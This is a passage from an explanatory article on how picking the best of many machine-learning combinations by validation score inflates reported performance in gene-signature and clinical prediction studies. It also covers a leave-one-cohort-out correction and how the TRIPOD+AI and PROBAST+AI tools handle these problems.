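Papers on gene signatures, which are sets of genes whose activity predicts how patients will fare, often include several cohorts, so they look safer than this invented report. In many of them, researchers try about a hundred combinations of algorithms, usually pairing one that narrows the list of genes with another that turns the remaining genes into a risk score.

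*Identification macrophage signatures in prostate cancer by single-cell sequencing and machine learning* describes the steps clearly:

1. The researchers screened genes one at a time in a training cohort, keeping those linked to progression of the disease.
2. They fitted 101 combinations of ten algorithms to the training cohort.
3. They calculated each model's concordance index in five validation datasets.
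4. They declared the model with the highest average index the best.

Step 4 makes the five datasets part of the search. The average is a reasonable way to pick a model, but using it leaves no dataset to test the winner on. The TRIPOD+AI statement (Collins et al.) defines evaluation data as data distinct from those used for training, tuning or model selection. Under that definition, this study has no evaluation data for its chosen model.

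The design is easy to copy because the R package Mime automates it. *Immune Evasion Mechanism Mediated by ITPRIPL1 and Its Prognostic Implications in Glioma* used Mime to fit 98 combinations, and *Machine learning reveals diverse cell death patterns in lung adenocarcinoma prognosis* compared 70 combinations on three validation datasets. Both chose the combination with the best average index in the validation data.

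How much this inflates the score depends heavily on the number of validation cohorts. *A multicohort machine-learning prognostic signature reveals inflammatory immune remodeling and statin sensitivity*, a study of the brain cancer glioblastoma, trained 76 combinations on one cohort and scored them on nine others. Some models, including random survival forests, had a concordance index above 0.9 in the training cohort. The researchers sensibly distrusted those scores and chose the combination with the highest average across the nine validation cohorts, 0.668.

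If the index has a standard error of 0.05 in each cohort, its average over nine cohorts has a standard error of about 0.017. Choosing the best of 76 equally good combinations would then inflate the average by 0.04 if their errors were independent and by 0.02 if they had a correlation of 0.8. *Impact of glioma metabolism-related gene ALPK1 on tumor immune heterogeneity* chose among 101 combinations using only two validation sets, so the same assumptions give inflation of 0.09 with independent errors and 0.04 with correlated ones. The further performance curves for the chosen model were drawn on the same datasets, so they are not independent confirmation.

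The glioblastoma study has another problem, which may matter more. Before fitting any model, the researchers selected 57 genes whose links to survival were stable across all ten cohorts. This is a sensible way to find genes that matter in many groups of patients, but it leaks outcomes from the nine validation cohorts into all 76 combinations, so even a combination picked at random would probably score too high.

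A variant of the design includes the training cohort in the average. *Development and validation of a machine learning-based risk model for metastatic disease* ranked 101 models for men with prostate cancer by their mean AUC over the training and testing cohorts. This ranking favours models that memorise the training data. For example, a model with an AUC of 0.98 in training and 0.66 in testing averages 0.82, so it ranks above one that scores 0.75 in both.

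A random survival forest came first in that study, although it scored much higher on the training data than on the test data, which the researchers attributed to probable overfitting. They also kept four simpler models. When they resampled the data by bootstrap, the forest had a concordance index of 0.941, while the simpler models scored about 0.72. As in the earlier bootstrap examples, the resampling may have produced this lead, so the lead is weak evidence that the forest predicts better.

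### Correcting the choice from a published table

These papers often print every combination's score in every validation cohort, which is more detail than most reports of a search include. A reader can use those scores to correct for the inflation caused by choosing the best combination, without training any models. The reader leaves out one cohort, chooses the combination with the highest average score in the others, and records its score in the omitted cohort. After doing this for every cohort, the reader averages the recorded scores.

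Here is an invented example with three combinations:

| Combination | Cohort 1 | Cohort 2 | Cohort 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| C | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

A has the highest average across all the cohorts, so the paper would report 0.67. When cohort 1 is left out, B has the highest average, and it scores 0.64 in cohort 1. A has the highest average when either cohort 2 or cohort 3 is left out, and it scores 0.62 in cohort 2 and 0.67 in cohort 3. The corrected average is the mean of these three scores, 0.64.

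With three cohorts, the correction is rough and probably a little pessimistic, because each choice rests on two cohorts instead of three. With nine, it should work better. The correction cannot remove the bias from a gene screen that used the validation cohorts. To remove that bias, the researchers would have to repeat both the screen and the training with each cohort left out in turn, or test the model on a new cohort.

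### What the reporting and appraisal tools cover

Reviewers can check a prediction study against TRIPOD+AI, a checklist of 27 main items that authors should report. A supplement, *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024), explains each item in more detail. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) has 34 questions for judging a study's quality and risk of bias, 16 about developing a model and 18 about evaluating it.

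| Audit question | What authors should report under TRIPOD+AI | What assessors check under PROBAST+AI |
|---|---|---|
| How many configurations? | All building steps and tuned settings, but no count | No question |
| Which data chose the winner? | How the team divided its data, and its criteria for choosing a model | Leakage, if the team split its data into training and test sets |
| Which data produced the headline score? | The data behind each estimate | Whether the team did more than score the model on its development data |
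| Was the whole search inside the validation? | Whether the team repeated all building steps | Whether the team repeated all development steps, if it used resampling |
| How many patients had the outcome? | The number in each analysis, including tuning | Whether the sample size was reasonable |
| Are all results shown? | Every evaluation of performance, with no explicit mention of rejected configurations | No question |

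A team can follow TRIPOD+AI fully and still publish an inflated score. Collins and colleagues state that the checklist is not a tool for appraising quality, so a team complies even if it reports that it left the search outside its cross-validation. The separate checklist for abstracts covers the building steps, the method of internal validation and the performance estimates, but not how the team chose among several models. A clinician who reads only the abstract may therefore not learn that the team searched.

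Applying PROBAST+AI would identify the main fault in the invented relapse study, because the team used cross-validation without repeating the choice of configuration. But the answer to the tool's question on this point would be "no" however many configurations the team had tried, so it doesn't indicate how large the inflation might be.

The problem with the hundred-combination design is harder to detect. Its validation scores come from separate cohorts, so the question about resampling doesn't apply to them, and the question about leakage refers to data that a team has split into training and test sets. An assessor could still rate the study lower, because Moons and colleagues write in their glossary that evaluation data should ideally differ from the data used for model selection. They also recommend assessing each model in a study separately. That is impractical for 5,000 configurations,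 and assessing only the winner can miss the part luck played in its selection.

*Preliminary appraisal of machine learning–based prediction models* (Carriero, de Hond and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shorter set of five questions for a first look at a paper. Reviewers who use any of these tools should also check how many configurations were tried and which data were used to choose the winner.

### How published studies fare

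*Risk of bias of prognostic models developed using machine learning*, a systematic review of cancer studies, applied the original PROBAST tool to 152 newly developed models:

| Question | Yes or probably yes | No or probably no | No information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did enough patients have the outcome? | 29% | 51% | 20% |
| Did the researchers account for overfitting and optimism? | 34% | 55% | 11% |
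| Did they avoid selecting predictors one at a time by their link to the outcome? | 45% | 32% | 23% |
| Did they evaluate performance appropriately? | 18% | 57% | 24% |

Both small cohorts and uncorrected optimism are therefore common. A "yes" on the overfitting question is a broad judgement, so the 34% does not measure how many teams repeated their whole search.

All 40 studies reviewed in *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction in aortic dissection* had a high or unclear risk of bias, and only seven included external validation, each with a small cohort. More than 60% of the studies selected features or filled in missing values before splitting the data. The reviewers warn that standard appraisal tools may not fully detect such problems.

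Papers often don't report enough detail to judge the model. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* used the original PROBAST rather than the newer tool, partly because many of the studies it reviewed did not report how they tuned their models or prevented leakage. According to the review, a full assessment with the newer tool would probably have found mostly missing information rather than proven bias.

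Code could fill some of these gaps, since a reader can count the options in a search program even if the paper never gives a total. But only 12% of about 4,000 clinical prediction studies had shared their code, and that code was rarely reproducible. These findings come from an AI-assisted review by researchers at Dana-Farber Cancer Institute and MIT, reported in OncLive's *AI-Assisted Scoping Review of Code Sharing in Clinical Prediction Model Research* (2026).

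*Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-Code) for code repositories* (Pollard, Sounack and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned checklist to make shared code more complete. A repository would be most useful for an audit if it included the dated history of the code as well as the final version, because a team may have deleted a classifier or an outcome definition after seeing its score.
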